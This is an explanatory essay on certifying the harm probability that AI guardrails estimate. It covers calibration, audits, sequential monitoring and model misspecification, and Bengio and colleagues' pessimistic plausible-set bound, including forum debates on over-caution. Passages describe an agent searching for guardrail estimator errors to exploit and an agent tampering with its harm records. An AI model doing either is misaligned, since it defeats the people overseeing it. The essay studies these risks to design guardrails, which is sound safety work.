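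The developer can also correct the tail probability by pooling standardized errors across calibration cases. At x = 2, the harm threshold lies three of the network's standard deviations above its mean. The developer can count how often the true parameter lies at least that far above the network's mean in calibration cases at any x. If the network halves the variance everywhere, this happens in about 17 of 1,000 cases, which corrects the estimate from 0.00135 to about 0.017. Most of those 17 cases involve no harm, so the method does not rely on rare harmful simulations, but it assumes that the upper tail is wrong in the same way at every query. For the network with offsetting errors, the corrected estimate at x = 2 would be 0.0021, still only about an eighth of the correct value.

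A developer can calibrate the harm probability directly by recording whether harm occurred in each simulated case, grouping the cases by the network's predicted probability, and replacing each prediction with the observed frequency in its group. This corrects the average within each group, but two queries with the same prediction can still have very different exact probabilities.

*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites impossibility results for conditional means that resemble those for regions, and a harm probability is the conditional mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1. Every query might have a 2% chance of harm, or 2% of queries might always lead to harm and the rest never. If no query occurs twice, calibration data look the same in both cases, so no method that relies on such data alone can tell whether a particular query's harm probability is 2%, 0% or 100%.

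If the developer assumes that similar queries have similar harm probabilities, they can calculate how many simulations are needed to bound a group's harm rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes at least 299 cases from the group, all harmless. If the group is all observations with x between 2 and 2.2, collecting 299 cases takes about 16,000 simulations. In this example, about six of the 299 would be harmful, so the group would correctly fail. A limit of one in a million would take about three million harmless cases from the group, which would require about 160 million simulations.

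The developer can also use the rank argument to set the guardrail's threshold without correcting any probability. The developer runs the network on simulated cases in which harm occurred, sorts its harm estimates, and sets the threshold low enough to block at least 95% of new harmful cases on average. This requires at least 19 harmful cases, or about 3,100 simulations in the Gaussian example. With many harmful cases, the threshold would settle near 0.00005, and the guardrail would block about 21% of all queries. An exact posterior would block the same queries with a threshold of about 0.003, because the network and the exact posterior rank the queries in the same order. The guarantee limits the share of harmful cases that get through, but it does not give the probability of harm for any allowed action.

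## What can be certified when real queries differ from the training model?

Every guarantee in the previous section assumes that real queries come from the same prior and simulator as the calibration cases. When they do not, more simulations cannot show how often the system is wrong about the real world. Some certificates are still possible, but they need information from outside the model, mainly real cases whose true outcome someone has checked. When the harm is rare, certifying it takes a great many of these cases.

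### Five parts of the error in deployment

Hülskamp and colleagues derive an exact formula for the average error of a PFN, the table-reading network from earlier sections, on real tables. They call the process that generates a table a task, and they compare the network with an ideal predictor that knows each task. Let λ be the share of real tasks that the training prior could have produced, at whatever frequency. The network's excess log loss is then:

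excess loss = coverage + λ × (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Suppose the training prior contains two kinds of machine. Routine machines make up 90% and cause harm 1% of the time, and risky ones make up 10% and cause harm 20% of the time. With no labelled rows, the exact answer is the average, 2.9%, but the network returns 2%. In deployment, 45% of the machines are routine, 45% are risky, and 10% are a new kind that causes harm half the time, so λ is 0.9.

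| Term | What it measures | Sign | Weighted contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Distance from real tasks to the closest ones the prior can produce | Never negative | 0.022 |
| Amortization | Distance from the network's answer to the exact one, averaged over the training prior | Never negative | 0.002 |
| Context | Loss that even exact inference suffers because the data do not identify the task | Never negative | 0.028 |
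| Transport | Change in loss because deployment favours tasks that the network handles badly or well | Either | 0.106 |
| Off-support | Loss relative to the closest producible task, on tasks outside the prior | Either | 0.105 |

Pretraining controls only the amortization term. The transport and off-support terms also depend on the network, but developers cannot train it to reduce them without knowing the deployment distribution. In the example, a perfectly trained network would return 2.9%, lowering the total only from 0.263 to 0.217 nats.

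The transport term is negative when easy tasks are more common in deployment than in training, and the off-support term is negative when the network generalizes beyond its prior. Off-support cases include tables larger than any in training. Coverage compares only how the label depends on the inputs, so a table adds nothing to it if the inputs are unfamiliar but their relationship to the label is familiar.

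The formula does not certify a deployed system's error. Evaluating it requires the deployment distribution, and Hülskamp and colleagues describe measuring the terms that depend on that distribution as an open problem. Disagreement between networks does not separate the terms either. Even if the total were known, it would only be an average over tasks.

### Exact answers from a wrong model

Bayes' rule assigns probability only to explanations that the model contains. Suppose the sensor in the Gaussian example reads 1 too low and the model omits this bias. The true θ is 3, above the harm threshold of 2.5, but the readings average 2.

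| Number of readings | Exact posterior under the assumed model | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(1, 0.5) | 0.017 |
| 10 | N(1.82, 0.091) | 0.012 |
| 100 | N(1.98, 0.0099) | 0.00000009 |

More data make the answer worse, because the posterior narrows around 2, the value that would best explain the readings if the sensor were working correctly. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the general case, in which the posterior concentrates on a single "least bad" parameter value as data accumulate.

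*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists three forms of misspecification. The simulator may lack the real mechanism, the prior may give little weight to the parameter values that fit the data, or the observation may be unlike anything in the training simulations. The last is especially problematic for amortized networks. In the review's example, a network given data from a rare Category 5 hurricane could confidently return parameters that underestimate the peak storm surge.

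In such cases, a network can add its own error to the model's. Kühmichel and colleagues explain that the network's answer can diverge from the exact posterior for the assumed model so far that it no longer corresponds to any coherent Bayesian update. Dax and colleagues note that methods that evaluate the likelihood can be more robust, provided the observation is improbable but not impossible under the model. In the sensor example, though, MCMC would reproduce the figures in the table and confirm the wrong answer.

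### What checks on real observations catch

In a posterior predictive check, the operator draws parameters from the network's posterior, runs the simulator on each, and checks whether the real observation looks typical of the simulated data. This doesn't require knowing the true parameters or evaluating the likelihood. Dax and colleagues call it one of the few diagnostics sensitive to a faulty simulator.

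The errors this check catches depend on which feature the operator compares. If the real noise had variance 9 instead of 1, the spread of ten readings would almost always be larger than in any of 100 simulated sets, and the check would fail. The operator could not tell from a failure alone whether the simulator or the network was at fault, and a pass is even weaker evidence. At x = 2, the exact posterior predicts that a new reading will follow N(1, 1.5), while the network's answer predicts N(1, 1.25). The actual reading lies within one standard deviation of the mean under both predictions, so the check passes even though the network's harm probability is 12.6 times too low.

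Out-of-distribution detectors use only the observation and score how unusual it is compared with the training simulations. Kühmichel and colleagues suggest using any such score as a proxy for extrapolation error. In the Gaussian example, a detector that flags the most extreme 1% of simulated readings would flag any x beyond 3.64 in either direction. If the real values of θ had variance 4 instead of 1, it would flag about 10% of real queries, which would reveal that something had changed. But it would not flag x = 2, where the correct harm probability would now be 0.157 instead of 0.017.

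*Detecting Model Misspecification* offers a more direct test, which compares the ordinary posterior with a second one designed to predict the data well. If the model is misspecified, the second posterior keeps some spread no matter how much data arrive. In simulations with a wrong model, it was much wider than the ordinary posterior. Misspecification was harder to detect when the model had many parameters.

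None of these methods would detect the faulty sensor, because readings with mean 2 and variance 1 are exactly what a working sensor would produce if θ were 2.

### Overconfidence that recorded data cannot reveal

The sensor fault is invisible because the readings depend only on the sum of θ and the sensor's offset. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad (2026), in *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence*, prove that a learned prior can hide uncertainty about such invisible quantities. They study problems like imaging rock layers from sound waves or organs from a scan, where some features of the object never affect the measurements.

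Nobody can collect many true images of deep rock, so engineers often train a prior on an archive of images that an older method reconstructed from real measurements. The older method had to fill in the invisible features by assumption. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad show what the new prior inherits:

- If the archive stores random draws from the older method's posterior, the new prior moves towards the truth on the visible features. On the invisible ones, it keeps the older method's assumption exactly, given the visible features.
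- If the archive stores only the single best reconstruction for each measurement, as most do, the invisible features have no remaining spread once the visible ones are fixed. The prior's 95% interval for such a feature then has zero width and almost never contains the truth.

For example, an older method that set the sensor's offset to 0 in every reconstruction would produce an archive in which no sensor has an offset.

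No test on the measurements can detect this. The likelihood depends only on the visible features, so two worlds that differ only in the invisible ones produce measurements with the same distribution. Any statistic computed from those measurements, including a goodness-of-fit test, therefore behaves the same way in both. With a single-best archive, the archives and the learned priors also have the same distribution in both worlds. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that if an interval rule uses only the measurements and the archive and has 95% coverage in all such worlds, its intervals must have infinite expected length. The impossibility result for conformal regions came from having too few cases near each observation, but this one would hold even with unlimited measurements.

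Simulation-based calibration (SBC) misses the error for a different reason. The tester draws the "true" objects from the learned prior itself, so the ranks are uniform whatever that prior is. In the earlier example of the engineer who trained on the wrong prior, SBC detected the mistake because the intended prior was available for comparison, but here the intended prior is itself faulty.

If the standard deviation of an invisible feature is twice what the prior assumes, a correctly centred 95% interval contains the feature only 67% of the time. The researchers used synthetic truths to measure coverage on a groundwater problem and a seismic problem, comparing priors trained on archives with priors trained on the truths. The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals.

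| Problem and prior | Visible features | Invisible features |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater, trained on archive | 78% | 19% |
| Groundwater, trained on truths | 85% | 89% |
| Seismic, trained on archive | 95% | 81% |
| Seismic, trained on truths | 92% | 94% |

In the groundwater problem, the older method used the correct prior, so its failure came from keeping only one best reconstruction per measurement. The 33 original sensors could not detect changes along 69 directions in the parameter space. Adding six simulated boreholes, which measure the rock's permeability directly, brought the spread in six of those directions back towards the correct value, but the spread in the other 63 stayed collapsed.

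### How far the result extends

The theorem holds exactly only for features that have no effect on the measurements. The seismic features in the table have a weak effect, so their error could eventually be detected with enough data. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad give a lower bound on how much is needed. If the misstated part of a feature's variance adds only 1% of the noise variance to the measurements, then with fewer than 20,000 independent observations, every test has false-alarm and miss rates that add up to more than one half. At 0.1%, the same is true with fewer than two million observations. For nonlinear models without an exact invariance, the result about the inherited assumption holds only locally, around one chosen state.

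The theorems about archives concern an explicit learned prior, which an amortized network may not have. The researchers say that such a network raises the same question but is not covered by their analysis. The argument that measurements cannot distinguish the two worlds depends only on the likelihood, so it applies to any method, amortized or not, whenever harm depends on something that the recorded data cannot distinguish. It does not show how often that happens.

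### How many known truths an audit needs

An auditor can test the prior's spread by obtaining some true values by other means, such as drilling a well or checking the sensor against a better instrument. The auditor divides each error along the invisible directions by the prior's spread, squares the results and adds them up. If the sum is larger than chance would explain, the prior's spread is too small. The table shows how many true values the test needs for an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

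| True spread divided by claimed spread | One invisible direction | 6 directions | 69 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 91 | 16 | 2 |
| 1.05 | 1,286 | 215 | 19 |

These numbers do not depend on how strongly the measurements respond to the feature. They assume exact reference values, normal distributions, and a spread that is too small by the same factor in every direction. If the prior is wrong in only one of the 69 directions, testing them all together makes the error harder to detect, and testing that direction alone takes the number of references in the first column.

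The same references can also set a conformal threshold, which gives intervals with valid average coverage even if the prior is wrong. About 20 references are enough for a 95% interval. They must be exchangeable with future cases, an assumption that people can examine and debate but cannot verify. A handful of references provides little information about rare events, though, and a 99.9% interval needs at least 999.

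### Counting harms

An auditor can avoid modelling altogether by checking what happened after the system allowed an action. If the harm rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no harm is seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3.0, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Harm rate to certify | Cases needed if none is harmful | Cases needed if one is harmful |
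|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The auditor has to fix the number of cases and the number of harms permitted in advance. A system that only just meets the limit will usually fail. With a limit of 0.1% and no harms permitted, a system whose true harm rate is 0.05% passes 22% of the time, and one whose rate is 0.01% passes 74% of the time.

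The cases also have to be independent. If 3,000 queries come from 30 users and each user's queries are all safe or all harmful, the audit contains only 30 independent cases and the bound is about 10%.

An audit's result is an average over the kinds of query it sampled, so a later shift in the mix of queries can invalidate it. If no kind of query becomes more than ten times as common in deployment, the harm rate can rise at most tenfold, and certifying a harm rate below 0.1% would take about 30,000 harmless cases. An agent that searches for estimator errors to exploit could easily make some kinds of query more than ten times as common. If 1% of real queries are of a kind that could not have appeared in the audit, all of that 1% might be harmful, so no audit, however large, could certify a rate below 1% without further assumptions.

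### Monitoring without a fixed end

Operators usually want to monitor a deployed system continuously, but repeating an ordinary 5% test after every case raises the false-alarm rate above 5%. If the harm rate exactly equals the limit, an auditor who keeps testing will eventually reject the system. Sequential tests avoid this by keeping a running score.

Suppose the Gaussian network answers a stream of queries with x = 2, and the auditor wants to test whether the harm probability is really no more than its estimate of 0.00135:

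1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each harmful case, multiply the score by 10.
3. After each harmless case, multiply it by 0.988, which is (1 − 0.0135)/(1 − 0.00135).
4. Raise an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the harm probability is at most 0.00135 each time, the score's expected value never increases. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however often the auditor looks. The cases need not be independent, as long as each query's harm probability, given everything that came before, is no higher than the estimate. The estimate can also vary between queries, with the multipliers adjusted to match.

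With the exact harm probability of 0.017, the alarm comes after 111 to 196 cases on average, by which time there have typically been two or three harms. It comes later if the system was sound at first. After 1,000 cases in which the estimate was correct, the score would typically have fallen to around 1/9,000. If the harm probability then rose to 0.017, the alarm would come after about 450 more cases, including eight harms. Restarting the test regularly shortens this delay but creates more chances for false alarms.

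A similar score can certify that the harm rate is below 0.1%. The auditor multiplies the score by 1.0005 after each harmless case and by 0.5 after each harmful one, and stops when it reaches 20. This takes about 6,000 cases if none is harmful, twice as many as the fixed audit, but each harmful case adds only about 1,400 cases and does not end the attempt.

Sequential tests limit false alarms, but they don't limit how many harms occur before a true alarm. If the system estimates the probability of a harm at one in a million and the true probability is one in 100,000, the first test above, with its multipliers adjusted, would on average need between 214,000 and 378,000 cases, including two to four harms, to raise an alarm. If the harm is irreversible, even one may be too many. The operator can count near misses instead, but must then assume how often near misses turn into harms. Monitoring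 also depends on harms becoming visible soon enough to be recorded, and an action that the guardrail blocks has no outcome to count.

### When small errors feed into later steps

A system can also create its own unfamiliar queries by using one answer as part of the next query. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for models with thousands of parameters. The method divides the parameters into blocks and trains networks to draw some of the blocks given the current values of the others. A sampler then repeatedly updates every block in turn, without correcting the networks' draws.

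Let D be the networks' total error in one full sweep, measured as a KL divergence from the exact conditional distributions and averaged over the exact posterior. Stevenson and colleagues prove that a sampler that starts from the exact posterior is within tD nats of it after t sweeps, so the probability of any event is off by at most √(tD/2). If D is 0.001, this bound is 0.1 after 20 sweeps, but after 2,000 it reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out, and one of their experiments ran for 30,000 sweeps.

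They also prove that the long-run answer can be almost entirely wrong even if D is tiny. Their construction uses two unknowns, A and B, each 0 or 1. In one instance, B equals 1 with probability only 2% under the exact posterior. The network that draws A makes no error when B is 0. When B is 1, it should draw A = 1 half the time but does so 99.99% of the time. Because A = 1 makes B = 1 almost certain in the next update, the sampler leaves B = 1 only about once in 5,000 sweeps, while an exact sampler would leave in about half of them.

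As a result, the sampler spends 98% of its time at B = 1 instead of 2%. If B = 0 meant harm, the estimated probability of harm would be 2% instead of 98%. Yet D is only 0.077 nats, less than the 0.097 of the Gaussian example, because the average gives little weight to a situation that is rare under the exact posterior. Running the sampler for longer would not correct the error.

Errors can shrink as they pass from one step to the next. For a block with a normal prior, an error in the prior mean given to the network changes its answer by approximately that error times the ratio of posterior to prior variance. In the Gaussian example this ratio is 0.5, so each step halves the error passed to it. A ratio above 1 would amplify the error.

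Combining many posteriors can also magnify a small error. Dax and colleagues describe how to combine n single-observation posteriors by multiplying them and dividing by the prior n − 1 times, and warn that this amplifies errors in the network's learned prior. Suppose a network has learned exact inference for a prior variance of 0.9 instead of 1. For one reading of 2.7, it gives a harm probability of 0.038 instead of the correct 0.052. For 100 readings that average 2.7, the combined posterior gives 0.17 instead of the correct 0.96.

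Stevenson and colleagues found much smaller errors in practice than their worst case allows. They compared the sampler's draws with those of conventional MCMC methods using the classifier two-sample test described earlier, in which 50% accuracy is no better than chance. For a model of school test scores with 21,757 parameters, accuracy was 51% on the parameters shared by all schools and 76% on all parameters together. For a model of bicycle hire at 200 stations, accuracy was 62% on the shared parameters and 100% on all parameters together, the latter probably because of a small but consistent bias in one type of station-level parameter. They consider such errors less worrying in practice and say longer training can reduce them. The close match on shared parameters is reassuring if harm depends on one of them, but less so if it depends on many local parameters at once, because small biases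 in the same direction can add up.

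## What if the harm estimate comes from the most pessimistic plausible theory?

Calibration sets and audits protect against future queries that resemble past ones, but an agent looking for weaknesses in a guardrail will also try others. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of harm that holds whatever action the agent proposes. The bound uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data, rather than an average over theories. It assumes that the posterior over theories is exact and that the true theory had nonzero prior probability.

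A theory here is one complete hypothesis about how observations and harm arise. Suppose that four theories remain after some data, and that an agent proposes an action:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The usual Bayesian estimate is the sum of the products, 0.033, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. But only one theory is true, and if it is C, the real probability of harm is 0.30. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote fails if that member is in the minority, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, here 0.90, is always a safe upper bound. However, a large enough set of theories will always include one that predicts disaster, so the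 method needs a rule for ignoring theories that the data have made implausible.

### When the data are independent

The simplest result assumes that observations are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes that the theories can be written as a finite or infinite list (a countable set), that the true theory τ* has positive prior probability, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of data. A theorem by Doob then implies that the posterior probability of τ* tends to 1, so after some number of observations N, τ* becomes the most probable theory and stays so.

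Let h(τ) be the harm probability under theory τ, and let τ′ be the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Once τ* is the most probable theory:

P(τ* | data) h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′ | data) h(τ′) ≥ P(τ* | data) h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | data) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′). In the table, τ′ is theory C, so the bound is 0.30.

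But nobody knows N. If D were the true theory, the bound of 0.30 would be wrong, because the data would not yet have made D the most probable. On average, each observation raises the log of the ratio between the true theory's posterior and a rival's by the KL divergence from the true theory to the rival. If that divergence is 0.001 nats, it takes about 6,900 observations to make the rival a thousand times less probable relative to the true theory. Once N has passed, the most probable theory gives the exact harm probability, so the product rule is mainly a hedge for the period before that.

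### Why the true theory keeps its weight

Data are not independent when an agent learns as it acts, because its earlier observations influence what it does next. The general result therefore treats a theory as a probability distribution over sequences of observations, where each observation can depend on all earlier ones. In this setting, the posterior may never concentrate on the true theory, but the probability it assigns to that theory is unlikely to fall close to zero.

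To see why, let W be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When the next observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies that posterior by p*(z)/m(z). Here p*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z, and m(z) is the average probability over all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. W changes by the inverse factor:

W_new = W × m(z)/p*(z)

Since z really does follow p*, the expected value of W after the observation is:

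E[W_new] = Σ p*(z) × W × m(z)/p*(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W

The sum runs over the observations that are possible under the true theory, and the probabilities m(z) add up to at most 1, so the expected value of W never increases. Such a quantity is called a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, used in the previous section for an auditor's running score, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

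If the true theory starts with a prior of 25%, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that its posterior ever falls below 1.25%. Bengio and colleagues show that no general guarantee can be much stronger. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival gives that observation a probability of 100%. If the two theories agree about everything afterwards, there is a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior drops to 0.0505% and stays there, just above the guarantee's threshold of 0.05% for that prior.

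### The plausible set

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced this set for a system that learns to imitate a person. A smaller α admits more theories. The set includes every theory with a posterior of at least α, because the combined posterior cannot exceed 1.

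If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory therefore stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The harm bound follows immediately, because the maximum over a set that contains the truth can't be lower than the true value:

harm probability under the true theory ≤ highest harm probability in the plausible set

The derivation does not depend on the action, so the bound holds for every possible action at once. As long as the true theory is in the set, an agent could search through a million actions without finding one whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

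If the four theories in the table started with equal priors of 0.25, the choice of α has these consequences:

| α | Theories in the set | Harm bound | Probability that the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.02 | at least 60% |
| 0.012 | A, B, C | 0.30 | at least 95.2% |
| 0.005 | A, B, C, D | 0.90 | at least 98% |

An operator who accepts a 5% chance of failure needs α below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. This allows the settings 0.012 and 0.005 but rules out 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.02, lower even than the Bayesian average. At 0.012, the set excludes D, so the bound fails if D is true. But a true theory's posterior falls from 0.25 to 0.01, as D's did, at most 4% of the time.

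Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no plausible set. This bound is the largest product in the first table divided by δ times the prior of the true theory, which gives 0.012/0.0125 = 0.96, compared with 0.30 from the plausible set. With a smaller prior or a stricter δ, the weaker bound easily exceeds 1 and becomes useless.

The plausible set is always finite. If the leading theory has a posterior of 0.5 and α is 0.01, the set contains at most 69 theories. But Bengio and colleagues expect the set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, and errors in that posterior can invalidate the bound.

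### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small problem in which they could compute the posterior exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, called arms. Each arm has ten on/off features, all visible to the agent. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features that it has on. Individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

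If a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden vectors is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four kinds of guardrail, at several thresholds for the acceptable harm probability:

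- **True theory.** This guardrail cheats by using the real harm probabilities. It had almost no deaths at low thresholds and many at a threshold of 10%. That is unsurprising, since 25 steps with a 10% risk each would be fatal 93% of the time.
- **Bayesian average.** This had no deaths at low thresholds. At higher ones it died often and usually collected less reward than the cheating guardrail.
- **Plausible set.** With α close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the Bayesian average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.
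- **Largest product.** This is the rule for independent data, which these data are not. It was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low α.

More risk increased the agent's reward up to a point. At the 10% threshold, the agent eventually lost more reward from early deaths than it gained from the riskier arms.

These results do not show that pessimism is better than averaging with a stricter threshold. The experiment could hardly have shown this, because the researchers drew the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the guardrails used as their prior. That makes the Bayesian average calibrated by construction. Pessimism should help when the prior is misleading, which the experiment did not test.

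The experiment does show what happens when α is too large. In a separate set of 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms at random and no guardrail intervened. The plausible set's estimate was at or above the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave an underestimate. With a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001.

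### Giving the true theory some prior weight

The bound guarantees nothing if the true theory has a prior of zero, because δ times zero is zero. This rules out the most common statistical models. In the Gaussian example, θ can take any real value, and a continuous prior gives each value a probability of zero. The user would have to replace the continuum with a list of values, such as a fine grid, that includes the true one.

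*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (Bengio, 2024) proposes using the set of all computer programs as the list of theories. Programs can express any computable hypothesis, and a prior proportional to 2^(−L), where L is a program's length in bits, gives each one some weight. This makes it plausible that the list includes a correct theory, but that theory's weight may be tiny. If the shortest correct program has 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10^(−301). The set parameter α would have to be even smaller, so almost any theory that the data have not flatly contradicted would count as plausible.

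Cohen and colleagues' partial answer is to collect observations before relying on the guarantee and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. If each observation halves the combined weight of the rivals relative to the true theory, a true theory that starts at 2^(−1000) reaches a posterior of one half after about 1,000 observations. They also describe a bad case, in which many rivals each disagree with the true theory at only one step, and that step is different for each rival. Each observation then eliminates only one rival, so the true theory's weight hardly grows.

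That case was central to a debate in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post that presented the imitation paper. A commenter pointed out that rivals of this kind would force the system to ask for help about 1/p times, where p is the prior of the truth, and expected p to be far too small for that. Cohen replied that the example was unrealistic at the start of learning, because a single paragraph of text as the first observation would probably eliminate at least half of the theories that outweigh the truth. Cohen argued that the rivals remaining later would mostly be treacherous theories, which predict well until an error would do the most damage, and that the relevant number would be their weight relative to the truth's. The commenter agreed that this ratio was crucial but feared it could be astronomically large, and neither had a way to estimate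 it.

More data may not help if the true theory is not among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two wrong theories. Suppose heads has a probability of 40% under one theory and 60% under the other. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior swings between the theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each in turn. If heads means harm and α is 0.01, the plausible set contains only the 40% theory whenever tails lead by 12 or more. The guardrail then gives a bound of 0.40 on the probability of harm, which is actually 0.50.

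*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum critique, calls the requirement circular because, to check it, the operator would have to verify that the system's theories describe the world adequately, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. It also says that no weaker guarantee holds if the requirement fails.

The charge of circularity is overstated, because it is easier to write down a broad class that includes the truth than to say which member is true. The lack of a fallback is a serious problem, because the theory that best predicts the observations can still be wrong about harm, as with the faulty sensor in the previous section. Even if the class includes the truth, the operator needs an estimate of its prior to choose α. Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance for estimating that prior, and they name this and the need to include the truth as the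 main weaknesses of their approach.

A complete theory of the world would also be too large to compute with. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Bengio suggests deriving bounds from partial theories instead, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before taking a risk. The 2025 paper adds that this might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. It remains an open problem.

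### Deciding what counts as harm

The bound treats harm as a yes-or-no event to which each theory assigns a probability. Nobody has to write down a definition of harm, but the data must contain information about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave building such data to future work. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI*, Bengio argues against having people label examples, because a system could too easily overfit them. The system would instead start from a plain-language description, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and infer a range of plausible interpretations from human writing. It would reject an action if any plausible interpretation counted the result as a major harm.

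Commenters in the forum discussion *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* doubted that this makes the problem easier. One argued that a system considering every possible definition of harm would be safe but useless. Choosing a range that includes the right definition and still permits useful actions may be about as hard as learning one good definition. Another commenter thought most of the difficulty lies in determining whether a theory predicts a bad outcome, especially when humans cannot understand the theory. AI safety researchers call a general form of this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

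Matt MacDermott, who wrote the paper with Bengio and colleagues, agrees that obtaining the posterior and the harm estimates is the hard part. He describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

The paper does address one specific danger, that an agent might tamper with the records of harm. Two theories can make the same predictions except that one concerns actual harm and the other recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no observation favours either theory, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. With a small enough α, both very probably remain in the plausible set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper. This protection may not last after a successful attempt, because false records count as evidence for the theory about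 recorded harm.

The same reasoning applies to the faulty sensor. A theory with a working sensor and a safe θ predicts the same readings as one with a faulty sensor and a harmful θ, so if the faulty-sensor theory starts with 5% of their combined weight, it always keeps 5%. The Bayesian average settles at a harm probability of 0.05, but the plausible set gives a bound of 1 for any α up to 0.05. The result for independent data does not cover this case because it requires theories that predict different data.

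### Over-caution

If the sensor in that example actually works, the guardrail will block the action forever, no matter how much data arrives. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that some simple theories that wrongly predict harm may remain consistent with any dataset, however large.

Using the plausible set can also make the guardrail very cautious about ordinary uncertainty. In the Gaussian example, suppose each theory is one value of θ on a grid with steps of 0.01, weighted by the prior. Each theory gives a harm probability of either 0 or 1, so the bound is 1 whenever the set contains any value above 2.5. To keep a true value of 2.51 in the set with 95% probability, α must be below 0.0000085. The guardrail would then block every query with x above about −0.08, or 52% of queries, although the exact harm probability exceeds 1% for only 11%. It would block the action even at x = 0,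 where the exact probability is 0.0002.

In *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, one commenter expected this rule to paralyse a system, because the theory that harm follows whenever humans would not understand what is going on will always have a fair amount of weight. Another objected that a rule that only rejects actions ignores the harm that doing nothing can cause. A third replied that paralysis is tolerable in early systems, which could still do useful work such as research even if nobody could put them in charge of an emergency. This commenter worried more that the people running the system might keep reducing its caution until it became useful.

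That worry applies to α. In the example with four theories, raising α from 0.012 to 0.1 lowers the bound from 0.30 to 0.02. The operator can't tell from the data whether the change was justified, because that depends on the unknown prior of the true theory.

### Asking a mentor

Bengio and colleagues take their suggested remedy for over-caution from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Its agent learns to maximize a reward and can hand any decision to a trusted mentor. The agent collects theories, starting with the most probable, until they cover a share β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward under those theories. It hands the decision to the mentor when the mentor's way of acting looks much better than this plan, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

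Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. A theory could match the true world until E happens and then predict zero reward forever. Until E happens, both theories predict the same observations, so this theory's weight remains a fixed fraction of the true theory's. If β is close enough to 1, the theory stays in the set, and the agent avoids causing E or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior of this theory. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999.

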